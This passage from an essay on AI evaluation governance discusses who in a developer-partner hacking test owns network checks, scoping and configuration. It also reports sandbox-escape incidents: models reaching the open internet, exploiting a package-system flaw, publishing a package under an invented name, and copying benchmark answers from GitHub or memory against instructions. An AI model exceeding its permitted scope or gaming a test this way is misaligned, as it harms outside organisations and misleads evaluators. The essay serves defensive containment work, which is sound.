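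Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine sites, including the three without a significant fall in errors, and this may be the most important detail for shared AI tests. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in surgical patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, they report that eight of nine elements of the handoff were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and reported complications did not differ significantly. Better handoffs don't guarantee better outcomes, and two organisations could acknowledge every handoff correctly even though neither has tested the network.

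The hospital results probably apply best to shift changes within the partner's team. A 60-hour test involves several of these changes, and each incoming shift lead takes over runs she has not been watching, much as a night doctor takes over unfamiliar patients.

The I-PASS findings carry over less well to handoffs between the two companies. The residents worked for the same hospital, shared a profession and did the same handoff every day. A developer and a partner may exchange network settings only a few times a year, under a confidentiality agreement, and each has some commercial reason not to mention its doubts. I-PASS also changed how people passed on information, not who had authority, so the study doesn't directly support giving every step a single owner.

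### Two objections

People can fill in an ownership map once and never look at it again. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient handoffs. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls maintaining compliance the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

A shared test can use the same idea by making the next step depend on the map. The developer's access engineer could hold back the key to the model until the security lead has recorded her check of the network. A forgotten check then causes a delay that people will notice. Without such a link, the objection seems largely right about most tables, so the organisations should keep the map short and drop it for tests that hardly need one. A question-and-answer test of a public model without tools may need only an owner at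 each company and a phone number.

The other worry is that a named owner becomes a scapegoat. A company could give a junior employee a step she can't control, then blame her when it fails. The check on access and authority offers some protection. If the security lead never got a login, the map shows that someone gave her a job she couldn't do. An owner should also be able to refuse a step in writing, and the refusal should go to a manager who can fix the problem or take over the step.

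An ownership map can still discourage people from reporting near misses. An owner who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, and the map shows her which near misses are hers. Managers can reduce this risk by treating prompt reports leniently, but a company that wants someone to blame can still use the map to find them. Leaving owners off the map doesn't remove the danger, because the company may then blame whoever last changed the settings.

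### What current frameworks require

Existing standards support assigning responsibility, but they mostly address one organisation at a time. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication. It also asks for policies on third-party risks and plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. A developer and a partner could each follow this advice and still each believe the other was checking the network.

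The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on the developer's responsibilities. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the management of severe risks at every level of the company. These roles are all within the company that provides the model.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closest to an ownership map. One of its controls calls for the organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties, but the standard leaves the organisations to decide how to divide them.

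On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published the most specific guidance on tests, a set of ten voluntary key practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance calls AI agents "SI agents" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which are the kind usually used in a shared hacking test.

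An "SI control incident", in the agencies' definition, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. Near misses have a definition of their own. The practices follow five stages, which National Law Review sets out in detail:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2): give agents only the access they need, build ways to cut them off quickly, hold drills and assess the risks before starting.
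- Detect (3 and 4): define each agent's boundaries, monitor it at several levels and test the monitors. Operators can also place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area.
- Respond (5 and 6): preserve evidence, shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent obtained.
- Recover (7): verify containment before restarting.
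- Report (8 to 10): notify the affected parties and the government, and share information with the public where appropriate.

These tasks would cover most of the rows in the worked example, but a rule for dividing them between two organisations is hard to find. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions one in its account of the document. Both describe duties of "operators" or "organizations", and in the Irregular tests it isn't obvious which company was the operator.

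Monitoring is the clearest example of a step that neither party can carry out alone. Practice 3.2 covers the model, the harness, the host machines and the network, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. In a shared test, the developer and the partner usually each control only some of those layers. Under another practice, an organisation revokes the credentials "under the organization's control", so someone else has to revoke the rest.

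Senior leadership, in a sense, owns the decision to start or restart, because it must be satisfied with the risk. But a shared test involves two senior leadership teams, and they may disagree.

Two NIST drafts on other subjects divide security duties between organisations. According to Wiley Rein's *Updates To NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus On Cloud Services* (2026), NIST's draft report on protecting the digital tokens that give access to cloud services suggests that the cloud provider should secure the underlying infrastructure and manage how it issues tokens, while the customer agency assesses its own risks and configures the service. The October practices refer to that report. A NIST draft on AI data centres treats security as shared among the operators, the tenants and the owners of the models, though Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that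 the draft puts more weight on the operators.

The agency had also heard about the gap at a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. People there stressed that incident responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities.

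For now, the developer and the partner have to settle in their contract what the frameworks leave open. National Law Review advises companies to review the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity in their agreements with model developers. The developer and the partner could attach the ownership map to such an agreement. That would give the partner's records manager the right to have the developer's transcripts kept, and the developer's security lead the right to test the partner's network.

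## Which organisation answers for a step nobody assigned

Even a careful ownership map can leave out a step. The invented map above had no row for reviewing transcripts after the test, and both organisations could have signed it without noticing. They can agree in advance on a default rule for who answers for any step missing from the map.

A default rule is useful mainly before the test, because the organisation that must answer for every unassigned step has a reason to look for such steps while there is still time to assign them. Without a rule, each organisation can ignore an unassigned step and hope that the other is responsible for it.

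### Three possible rules

The developer could answer for every unassigned step, whoever operates the test environment could, or both could answer jointly. To compare these rules, suppose a map lists nobody to check whether the test machines can reach the internet.

If the developer answers for unassigned steps, it is responsible for checking the network. This seems fair, because the developer agreed to switch off the filters and wants the results. It probably also knows the most about what the model could do with an open connection, and it can often withhold the access key until someone has done the check. Under this rule, each of the four developers in the Irregular tests would have had a reason to test the network, and any one of them could have found that it was open.

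But the developer may have no login to the partner's machines, and sometimes it takes no part in the test. In 2026, the US testing firm Frontier Security tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 using software from UK AISI. Frontier's network rules blocked most of the web but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable, and the model copied the test answers from there, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it without telling Moonshot. It would be odd to hold Moonshot responsible for how an outside tester sets up its own network.

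If the operator of the environment answers for steps nobody assigned, the check goes to people who can inspect the settings and change them. One check also protects all of the operator's customers, so a single test by Irregular could have kept all four developers' models off the internet. But a lapse exposes all of those customers too, and the engineers who set up the network may end up checking their own work. The rule is also of little use if the two organisations first have to argue about which of them is the operator. This was unclear in the Irregular tests, which Anthropic and Irregular each described as their own.

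Joint responsibility would let outsiders complain to either organisation without working out which one made the mistake. It also gives both organisations a reason to check. Each may check less often because it relies on the other, but a small drop does no harm. Suppose a sole owner would do the check 90% of the time, and that under joint responsibility each organisation does it with probability q, independently of the other. The chance that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − q)², which is above 90% as long as q is above about 68%. If q drops to 60%, the chance falls to 84%.

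These numbers are invented, and the independence is doubtful because two organisations that both believe the network is closed will tend to skip the check together. If they always did, the chance would be no better than q. Joint responsibility therefore seems better suited to compensating people after a harm than to getting a check done beforehand. A sole owner has to record a result and can't assume that somebody else already has one.

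### How drug trials handle unlisted duties

Drug companies have the same problem, and US law has a default rule for it. The company behind a clinical trial, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to do some or nearly all of the work. Section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows the sponsor to transfer its legal duties to that contractor. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of the code, gives these conditions:

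- The sponsor must describe the transfer in writing.
- If the sponsor transfers only some duties, the document must describe each one. A general statement is enough only if the contractor takes on all of them.
- A duty that the document doesn't cover "shall be deemed not to have been transferred", so it stays with the sponsor.
- The contractor must follow the regulations for each duty it accepts, and it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails.

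Suppose a developer and a partner adopted this rule, and their contract listed "build the simulated network" and "score the runs" but didn't mention confirming that the network was closed. The developer would remain responsible for that check. The developer's lawyers would want to list everything they expected the partner to do, and the partner would want to read the list closely because it could face penalties for anything on it.

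International guidance leaves even more responsibility with the sponsor. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (E6(R3), 2025), the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for the activities it transfers. It must judge whether a contractor is suitable and oversee the important work, including any that the contractor passes to a subcontractor. The contractor must tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect participants' safety or the results. Elaine Tseng, a lawyer at King & Spalding, similarly said of US trials in FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs* that delegating work doesn't rid a sponsor of its potential liability.

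The latest version of the guideline refers to "service providers" instead of contract research organisations because sponsors increasingly hire smaller companies for single tasks such as running electronic systems, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025). Such labels can matter a good deal in enforcement. Redica, which sells data on regulatory inspections, describes a 25-day inspection of CoreLab Partners in 2010. CoreLab wasn't a contract research organisation, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote several of its findings as if the company were a sponsor and its radiologists were clinical investigators. Redica argues that an unclear transfer of duties makes findings very difficult to write.

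If a trial has several sponsors, the ICH guideline makes all of them responsible for anything their agreement doesn't assign to one of them. The guideline therefore uses two of the three rules above, depending on whether the other organisation is a hired provider or a fellow sponsor.

The comparison with AI tests fails in several ways. The US rule divides up duties that already exist in law. The same regulations require the sponsor to ensure proper monitoring, keep records and report new risks. Nobody has written an equivalent list for AI tests, so a developer could accept that unassigned duties stay with it and still deny that checking the partner's network was ever a duty. The FDA can also inspect a sponsor's records, while the October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies are voluntary.

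Drug trials are also slower than hacking tests. A sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected studies as soon as possible, and within five working days. A hacking test can begin and end in less time than that. Unlike participants in a drug trial, the companies whose systems the models entered in 2026 had not agreed to take part.

### What cloud computing adds

Cloud companies divide responsibility by layer. Broadly, the provider secures the data centres and the underlying software, and the customer secures whatever it puts there and chooses the settings. According to Wiley Rein, NIST's draft report on access tokens follows this pattern and lists transparency among its principles for providers. NIST also recommends a shared-responsibility model when a company hires outsiders to handle security incidents. The contract should clearly set out the outsiders' duties,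 according to Morgan Lewis' *NIST Releases Updated Incident Response Guidance Under Its Cybersecurity Framework* (2025).

The transparency principle is useful for AI tests because a developer can't check settings that the partner won't describe. But the division by layer doesn't clearly assign the network check. Under that division, the customer should check outgoing connections because they are a setting, and it's unclear which organisation is the customer. The developer is a customer because it buys the test, though the partner usually chooses the settings. The partner also uses the developer's model, which makes the developer a provider as well.

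Cloud providers can publish one division of duties because they sell much the same service to thousands of customers, whereas a developer and a partner may change theirs with each test. Cloud customers also have more incentive to be careful, because a misconfigured service often exposes their own data, while an open test network mainly endangers strangers. Even with duties divided, attackers still get into cloud services through misconfigurations, according to Wiley Rein.

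### A default for shared tests

Drug trials are the better starting point because their default rule for unassigned duties depends on who initiated the work. A contract for an AI test could provide that "the organisation that commissioned the test answers for any step that the map does not assign and that is needed to keep the model within scope". The wording is broad to make up for the lack of a list of legal duties for AI tests.

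When a developer hires a partner to test an unreleased model, this clause assigns the network check to the developer. When a public institute designs a test for its own purposes and decides to allow internet access, as UK AISI did in July 2026, the institute is responsible for the check. If both organisations commission a test together, both answer for any unassigned step, and they should name one person to take it on. In each case the default has to name a person, perhaps the head of external testing, so that staff know whom to contact.

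A stricter rule would bar the test from starting until every step has an owner. The two organisations should adopt it too, but it works only for gaps someone has noticed.

The partner may become careless if it knows that the developer will answer for whatever the contract omits. This risk is one reason to copy the rest of the US rule, under which the contractor answers for everything it accepted in writing. The partner should also have to report any problem it sees, whoever is responsible for the step.

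### The problem of many hands

Governments have a related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome.

A shared test can easily produce the same situation. One engineer leaves an internet connection open, a colleague at the other company writes a prompt telling the model it has no internet access, a manager approves the start, and a reviewer reads a sample of transcripts that happens to look normal. Each can truthfully say that their own contribution would have done no harm without the others.

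Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better. He rejected the common approach of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected the other common approach, blaming the whole group, which holds someone who barely took part as responsible as the person who caused the harm.

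A default rule assigns a job in advance and need not decide who deserves blame afterwards. Thompson's criticisms therefore don't necessarily rule out developer responsibility or joint responsibility as a default, although the first resembles blaming the top and the second resembles blaming the group. A default rule also makes his questions easier to answer, because a head of testing who knew that every unlisted check was hers can't claim she thought it was someone else's.

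After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, citing "a blameless postmortem culture". Engineers use this term for reviews that look for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals, so that people will describe their mistakes openly. The promise avoids the problem of many hands for repairs, because Anthropic can start work without first establishing who caused what. Anthropic didn't claim sole fault, though, and wrote that safeguards on both its own side and its partner's could have prevented the incidents.

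Anthropic also can't make every repair itself. It plans more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but Irregular still has to change its own network, and Anthropic's plans don't cover tests for OpenAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic took this attitude only after its first run. If it had done so earlier, checking the network would have been its job.

### Whether responsibility threatens independence

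A developer that answers for unassigned steps will want a say in how the partner sets up the test, and this could distort the findings. The developer has a commercial reason to want a low score on dangerous abilities, because a high one may delay a release. If it controls the settings, it can shorten the runs, remove tools or add cautious instructions to the prompt, and describe each change as a safety measure. This can happen without bad faith, because staff with a release date to meet may find the more restrictive setting more reasonable. A partner that wants the next contract may not object.

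The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended that outside evaluators have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent evaluators when assessing controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

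The best reply is that the two organisations can agree on the safety settings together and leave the methods and conclusions to the partner. For a hacking test, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which outside addresses the test machines can reach | Both, and either can refuse a wider setting |
| Which systems the model may attack | Both |
| Which tasks the model attempts | Partner, within the agreed scope |
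| What counts as success | Partner |
| What the results mean | Partner |

Checking a safety setting reveals little about the partner's methods. For example, the developer's security lead can find out whether a machine can reach the internet without learning where the flag is or how the partner will score the runs.

Drug trials show that an organisation can answer for safety without controlling every judgement. ICH makes the sponsor ultimately responsible for its trial activities, but the sponsor may not take part in the decisions of the ethics committee that reviews the trial. Only committee members who are independent of the sponsor and the investigator should vote. Any auditors the sponsor appoints must be independent of the trial. The separation is far from complete, because the sponsor still designs the trial and chooses the auditors.

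Responsibility for internet access is harder to assign, because access affects both safety and the realism of the test. A developer that refuses it may prevent an accident but also lower the model's score. The refusal should probably stand, since protecting outsiders' systems matters more than a realistic score, but the partner must then be free to report the restriction and its possible effect on the result. Readers could then treat the score as a lower limit on what the model can do. The contract must allow the partner to publish this information, which a rule like OpenAI's requirement of written approval could hinder.

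A partner also depends on the developer for money and access to models, however the two divide up the settings. But this dependence exists under every default rule, so it is a weak reason to prefer a rule that leaves the network unchecked.

### What is public about contracts and liability

The contracts behind the 2026 tests aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them assigned the network check to someone, or whether one company had agreed to cover the other's losses (an indemnity). ComplexDiscovery, writing before Google's disclosure, reported that public accounts didn't include the relevant terms, and that liability would depend on the agreements, the facts and the applicable law.

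An indemnity would settle only how the two companies share the cost. It wouldn't normally take away the rights of an organisation that never signed the contract. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considered such outsiders when it advised companies to review their agreements for incidents that begin in a vendor's environment, including vendors with whom they have no relationship. A company without an agreement with the developer or the partner would have to rely on general law.

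One likely question is whether the developer and the partner took reasonable care, and the standard for that is still unclear. According to ComplexDiscovery, measures such as restricting outgoing connections and monitoring continuously are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard for AI tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the October practices will become the benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though the agencies expressly say the practices aren't legal guidance.

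This could plausibly happen through commercial contracts. Many require reasonable security in line with industry standards, and the parties often look to NIST to decide what that means, as Wiley Rein point out. However, the October practices appeared months after the Irregular test runs, too late to be much of a guide for them. A company could reasonably object to having its conduct in January or May judged by a document from October.

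NIST returned to vendors' duties in its November 2026 report on its May workshop. The programme included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, according to the slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management*. Participants discussed how model providers, cloud companies, resellers and other vendors may control the technical records and means of repair that others need during an incident. They saw a need for stronger contract terms on notices and vendors' responsibilities, audit rights, commitments to provide evidence, and clear lines of communication along the whole supply chain, according to ExecutiveGov.

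These are workshop participants' views and don't bind anyone. Audit rights would probably help most with an unassigned network check, because a developer can't sensibly answer for settings it has no right to inspect. Neither ExecutiveGov nor MeriTalk mentions a proposal for who should answer for a step that a contract leaves out. NIST plans more guidance but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk, so for now a default exists only if the developer and the partner write one into their contract.

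## Configuring, verifying and changing the test

Even when every step has an owner, someone can set up the test wrongly. The faults in the Irregular tests were ordinary, such as an open network and a fictional name that matched a real one. Developers make such mistakes in their own tests too. In August 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had made use of, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

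### Six settings and their owners

For each setting, one person proposes a value, another approves it, and a third checks that the running test uses the approved value. The table continues the invented example from the ownership map, with D for the developer and P for the partner.

| Setting | Proposes | Approves | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | P: network engineer | P: infrastructure lead | D: security lead |
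| Credentials in the environment | P: network engineer | P: infrastructure lead | D: security lead |
| Safeguards switched off | P: test lead | D: safeguards lead | P: test engineer |
| Target names | P: scenario designer | P: scenario lead | D: evaluation lead |
| Scope stated in the prompt | D: evaluation engineer | D: evaluation lead | P: scenario lead |
| Model version | D: evaluation lead | D: head of external testing | P: test engineer |

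The approver is the accountable owner of the setting, and the checker always works for the other organisation. The earlier map needs two more rows, one for credentials and one for the model version.

A connection outside the agreed scope needs a new approval of the scope first.

Passwords that the partner plants for the model to find should work only inside the test, and the key to the model itself should stay on a machine that the model can't reach. But no list of credentials will be complete. In UK AISI's July test, one of OpenAI's models used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Nobody could have listed that token beforehand, which is one reason to limit network access even when the partner has secured its own credentials.

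Either the developer or the outside partner may switch off the safeguards. UK AISI, for example, can disable a developer's filters itself as a trusted testing partner. Both organisations should therefore record which filters are off and who turned them off. The partner's test engineer can check that the filters are off by sending a few harmless requests that each one normally blocks, while the developer confirms that it is still logging the warnings.

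A prompt can state a scope but omit something important. UK AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't. It didn't explain how they could use the open internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause of what followed, according to OpenAI. A reviewer who checked only for a stated scope would have approved the prompt. It would be better to go through the network settings and check what instructions the prompt gives for each connection.

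The model version can change the risk a great deal. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that resembled its incidents. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A partner can't count on newer models being safer, though, and one of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of a model that it later released.

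### Checking the live environment

A setup document describes the intended configuration. If the network engineer wrongly believes that a rule blocks all outside traffic, the document will contain the same error, and the developer's security lead can read it carefully and still approve an open network.

She should instead try to get out of the test:

1. Start the machines exactly as they will run in the test, with the same software and settings.
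2. From every machine, including the targets, try to reach an outside website by its name and by its numerical address. Some faulty set-ups block only the names.
3. Try again with every credential that the model could find during the task.
4. Confirm that the link to the model works, so that a broken network doesn't pass for a closed one.
5. Run the same check on a machine that is known to be online, to show that the check can detect an open connection.

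The second and third steps matter because Anthropic's models reached the internet by different routes. A test from the model's own machine would have found the direct connection but could have missed connections that ran through the targets or required a password.

This kind of check finds connections that are already open, but not ones the model could open by exploiting a flaw. According to ComplexDiscovery, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access. They exploited an unknown flaw in the system that supplied software packages, then moved to another machine that was online. To look for such flaws, someone has to attack the sandbox before the test. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices from NIST and its partner agencies recommend this, but allow AI systems to carry out the attack only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

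### An allowed site that contained the answers

A careless check would have passed the network used in Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, in which the model copied the answers from GitHub. Frontier used a public benchmark, a standard set of tasks, whose official GitHub repository also contained the solutions.

The firm had expected the set-up to prevent outside access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. ComplexDiscovery reported that on 8 August 2026 the firm clarified that an allowlist (a list of permitted sites) had left GitHub reachable so that staff could maintain software packages. The model didn't try to break into any outside system, according to Forkast.

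People disagreed about whether to blame the model or the configuration. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, blamed both. He admitted there was "a leak in the sandbox", but said the model's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other models have. He may be right, but the guardrails wouldn't have mattered without the leak. The main damage was to the result because, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, a high score in such a test measures the sandbox's flaws rather than the model's skill.

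A checker who tried a few random websites would have found them blocked and approved the network. She also needed to work out what a model could get from each permitted site. This requires both the engineer who maintains the packages, who knows why GitHub is on the list, and the person who chose the benchmark, who knows where its answers are.

The simplest repair is to copy the necessary packages onto a machine inside the test and remove GitHub from the list. However, closing the network doesn't remove answers that a model has memorised. Irregular tested another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on finding flaws in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The partner therefore has to check the tasks as well as the network before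 it can trust a score.

### What a configuration record contains

After the checks, the two organisations should sign a record of what they found. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI tests, recommends keeping a record of each run that lists the date, the version of the environment or harness, the network policy in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the customer shared the infrastructure with others, and an identifier for the stored evidence.

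The word "effective" is important in that list because it refers to the connections that worked rather than the ones someone intended. Shared infrastructure matters because one fault can affect several customers, as it did at Irregular.

A test between two organisations also needs the prompt, the credentials and the results of the checks. For the invented 60-hour test, the record might look like this:

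| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Monday 17:00 to Thursday 05:00, London time |
| Environment | Harness version 3.2, with fingerprints of all machine images |
| Model | Exact version; hacking filters off, logging on |
| Network | Only the link to the model worked; D's security lead tested all 12 machines on Monday at 16:10 |
| Targets | Names and internal addresses; shutdown set for Friday |
| Prompt | Full text and fingerprint |
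| Credentials | Four planted passwords, valid only inside the test; key to the model held outside |
| Shared systems | Network gateway, which two other customers also use |
| Evidence | Storage location of transcripts and network logs |
| Signatures | Each approver and checker, with the time |
| Valid until | The end of this test, or any change that voids an approval |

A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too, so the signatures apply only to the version that people checked.

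Each person should sign only for the entries they approved or tested. A single signature from a senior manager at the bottom would make it hard to tell what the manager had checked.

A good record also saves work after a fault comes to light. Anthropic had to search its transcripts to learn which runs had been online. The first stage of its broadest search flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. With reliable network records, the company could have started from a list of the affected runs. But if the records had been based only on the belief that the network was closed, they would have wrongly listed those runs as offline.

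SC Media argues that customers should have a contractual right to ask which of their past runs used a faulty configuration. This seems reasonable, and it would also give the partner a reason to keep good records from the start. A contractual assurance that the environment is isolated can't replace this right, because customers would use the right only after the assurance had turned out to be false.

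### When two checks are little better than one

Suppose each organisation misses 10% of configuration faults. If they check independently, the chance that both miss a given fault is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose the partner checks first, and the developer trusts the partner enough to skip its own check half the time. When the developer skips, it misses everything. When it checks, it still misses 10%. The chance that a fault gets past both is:

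0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The inputs are invented, but they show how quickly a second check loses its value. The two organisations may believe they miss one fault in 100 when they miss more than one in 20.

The result can be the same even if the developer never skips a check. Suppose half of the faults that the partner missed came from an error in the setup document, and the developer relies on the same document. The developer will miss all of those and 10% of the rest, so both checkers will again miss 5.5% of faults. The benefit of a second check depends on how many faults the second checker finds among those that the first one missed. Those are often the difficult ones, so the second checker's general record may overstate how many it will find.

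The partner may also rely on the developer to check. If it skips a quarter of its checks as a result, its miss rate rises from 10% to 32.5%. Together the two organisations then miss about 17.9% of faults, more than one organisation would miss if it always checked.

Suppose there are 1,000 test environments and 100 of them have a fault. A single diligent check would leave ten faulty environments in use. Two independent checks would leave one, but if the developer skipped half its checks, the pair would leave five or six. A 10% fault rate is plausible. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged problems, including broken tasks and misconfigurations, in more than 10% of the environments it was using to train models. Those weren't partner tests, though, and many of the problems were unrelated to the network.

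A second check can also fail when people dismiss its warnings. With Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes mistook correct warnings from the automated monitors for false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The two organisations can make their checks more independent by using different methods. The partner's engineer could review the network rules while the developer's security lead tries to connect from the machines. The security lead should record her result before she sees the engineer's. Someone could also occasionally leave a harmless fault in a practice environment to see whether each checker finds it. This would replace the invented 10% with a measured figure, at least for simple faults.

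Irregular is setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about security and containment. The team should help, but its members work for the company that builds the environments and may share some of its assumptions. A customer that runs its own test of the network is less likely to make the same mistake as Irregular.

### Anthropic's practices for partners

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had asked all these organisations to commit to the practices, and in September it described the practices as requirements. They apply in full when a partner runs hacking tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

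The network is closed by default, and the only permitted outside connection is the link to the model. The access keys stay outside the environment. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise the model closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants partners to do this at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs and a rare escape may not appear in a short trial.

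The partner must then confirm that the model can solve the task in principle, because agents that can't reach their target often look for other ways to complete the challenge. This requirement partly conflicts with Irregular's use of impossible tasks to see which techniques a model tries. Anthropic has since added a task with no solution inside the permitted scope to its own pre-release tests. Impossible tasks are still useful, but they seem safest when the whole environment is simulated and no command can reach a real machine.

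A task can also become impossible during the test, as happened when one of Irregular's targets shut down mid-run. The partner should therefore check both that a solution exists and that the target will keep running until the test ends.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if someone has left the network open. It does not accept "You do not have internet access". If that statement is false, the model may conclude that the websites it sees are part of a simulation. One of Anthropic's models decided that it was on a full replica of the internet.

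However, models don't always follow instructions. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. That case involved a different model and a different kind of rule, but it supports keeping the network closed even when the prompt is clear.

The practices divide the work as follows:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Have the model probe the sandbox | Partner |
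| Confirm that the task is solvable | Partner |
| Monitor the runs as they happen | Evaluator, usually the partner |
| Verify the network before every evaluation | Not named; probably the partner |
| State the scope in every prompt | Not named |
| Decide whether an unreleased model can have internet access | Anthropic and the partner together |

For tests with internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Neither has a clear final say, so the ownership map should name a person to make that decision. UK AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

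Neither writing the scope nor verification has a named owner, which is a serious weakness because both failed in the Irregular tests. Anthropic called the prompt in those tests its own, so a partner could reasonably expect Anthropic to write the scope, while Anthropic could reasonably leave it to the partner, who knows the targets. Verification will probably fall to whoever runs the sandbox, so the organisation that made a mistake would also be responsible for finding it. The practices don't commit Anthropic to repeating the check, although in July it promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors.

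Even so, the practices are a clear improvement. A partner that followed them would have closed the network, and anyone who verified it properly would probably have found the open connections.

### Which changes void an approval

Someone may change the test configuration soon after it is approved. An engineer might open a connection to fix a broken download, or the developer might replace the model with a newer version. The two organisations should agree beforehand which changes void an approval, because an engineer with a deadline will be inclined to see most changes as minor.

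| Change | What to repeat | Who must hear before the runs continue |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule, permitted site or new machine | Connection test | D: security lead |
| New credential | Connection test with that credential | D: security lead |
| Model version or safeguards | Approval of the scope; probing of the sandbox | P: head of testing |
| Name of a company, domain or software package | Name check | D: evaluation lead |
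| Any wording in the prompt | Approval of the complete prompt | P: scenario lead |
| Length of the runs | Check of the target's lifetime | P: scenario lead |
| Scoring method | Nothing, but record the change | Nobody |

The person who makes the change should report it, and the harness should block a run if the fingerprints no longer match the signed record. Otherwise the rule depends on people remembering it when they are tired. An emergency stop needs no approval because it makes the test safer, but a restart needs approval and further checks by the organisations.

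An unchanged test can also become unsafe. A partner may invent a company name in March, confirm that no matching domain exists and reuse the scenario in June. If someone has registered the domain by then, the fictional target shares its name with a real website, but a record of the test environment would show no difference. Irregular therefore plans to review its evaluations before each run and to check continuously for new overlaps.

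The partner could register the matching domain itself, or use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But a model might recognise a reserved ending as a sign that the test is artificial, and neither method prevents a real company from using the same name under another domain. Google's model found login details by searching the web for the company's name.

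A made-up package name, unlike a made-up company name, can be dangerous because nobody has taken it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company's instructions mentioned a package that didn't exist in the public registry, and the model published one under that name. A checker who only looked for matches would have approved the name.

The content of permitted sites also changes. Someone could upload a benchmark's answers to a site the day after the security lead approved the site. A new model may be able to break out of a sandbox that contained an older one, so changing the model voids more than one approval in the table.

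An approval should therefore expire even if nobody changes the test. The connection test could be valid for a single start, and the name check for a day. These limits are suggestions, but both checks are easy enough to repeat often.

### Checks in a 48-hour test

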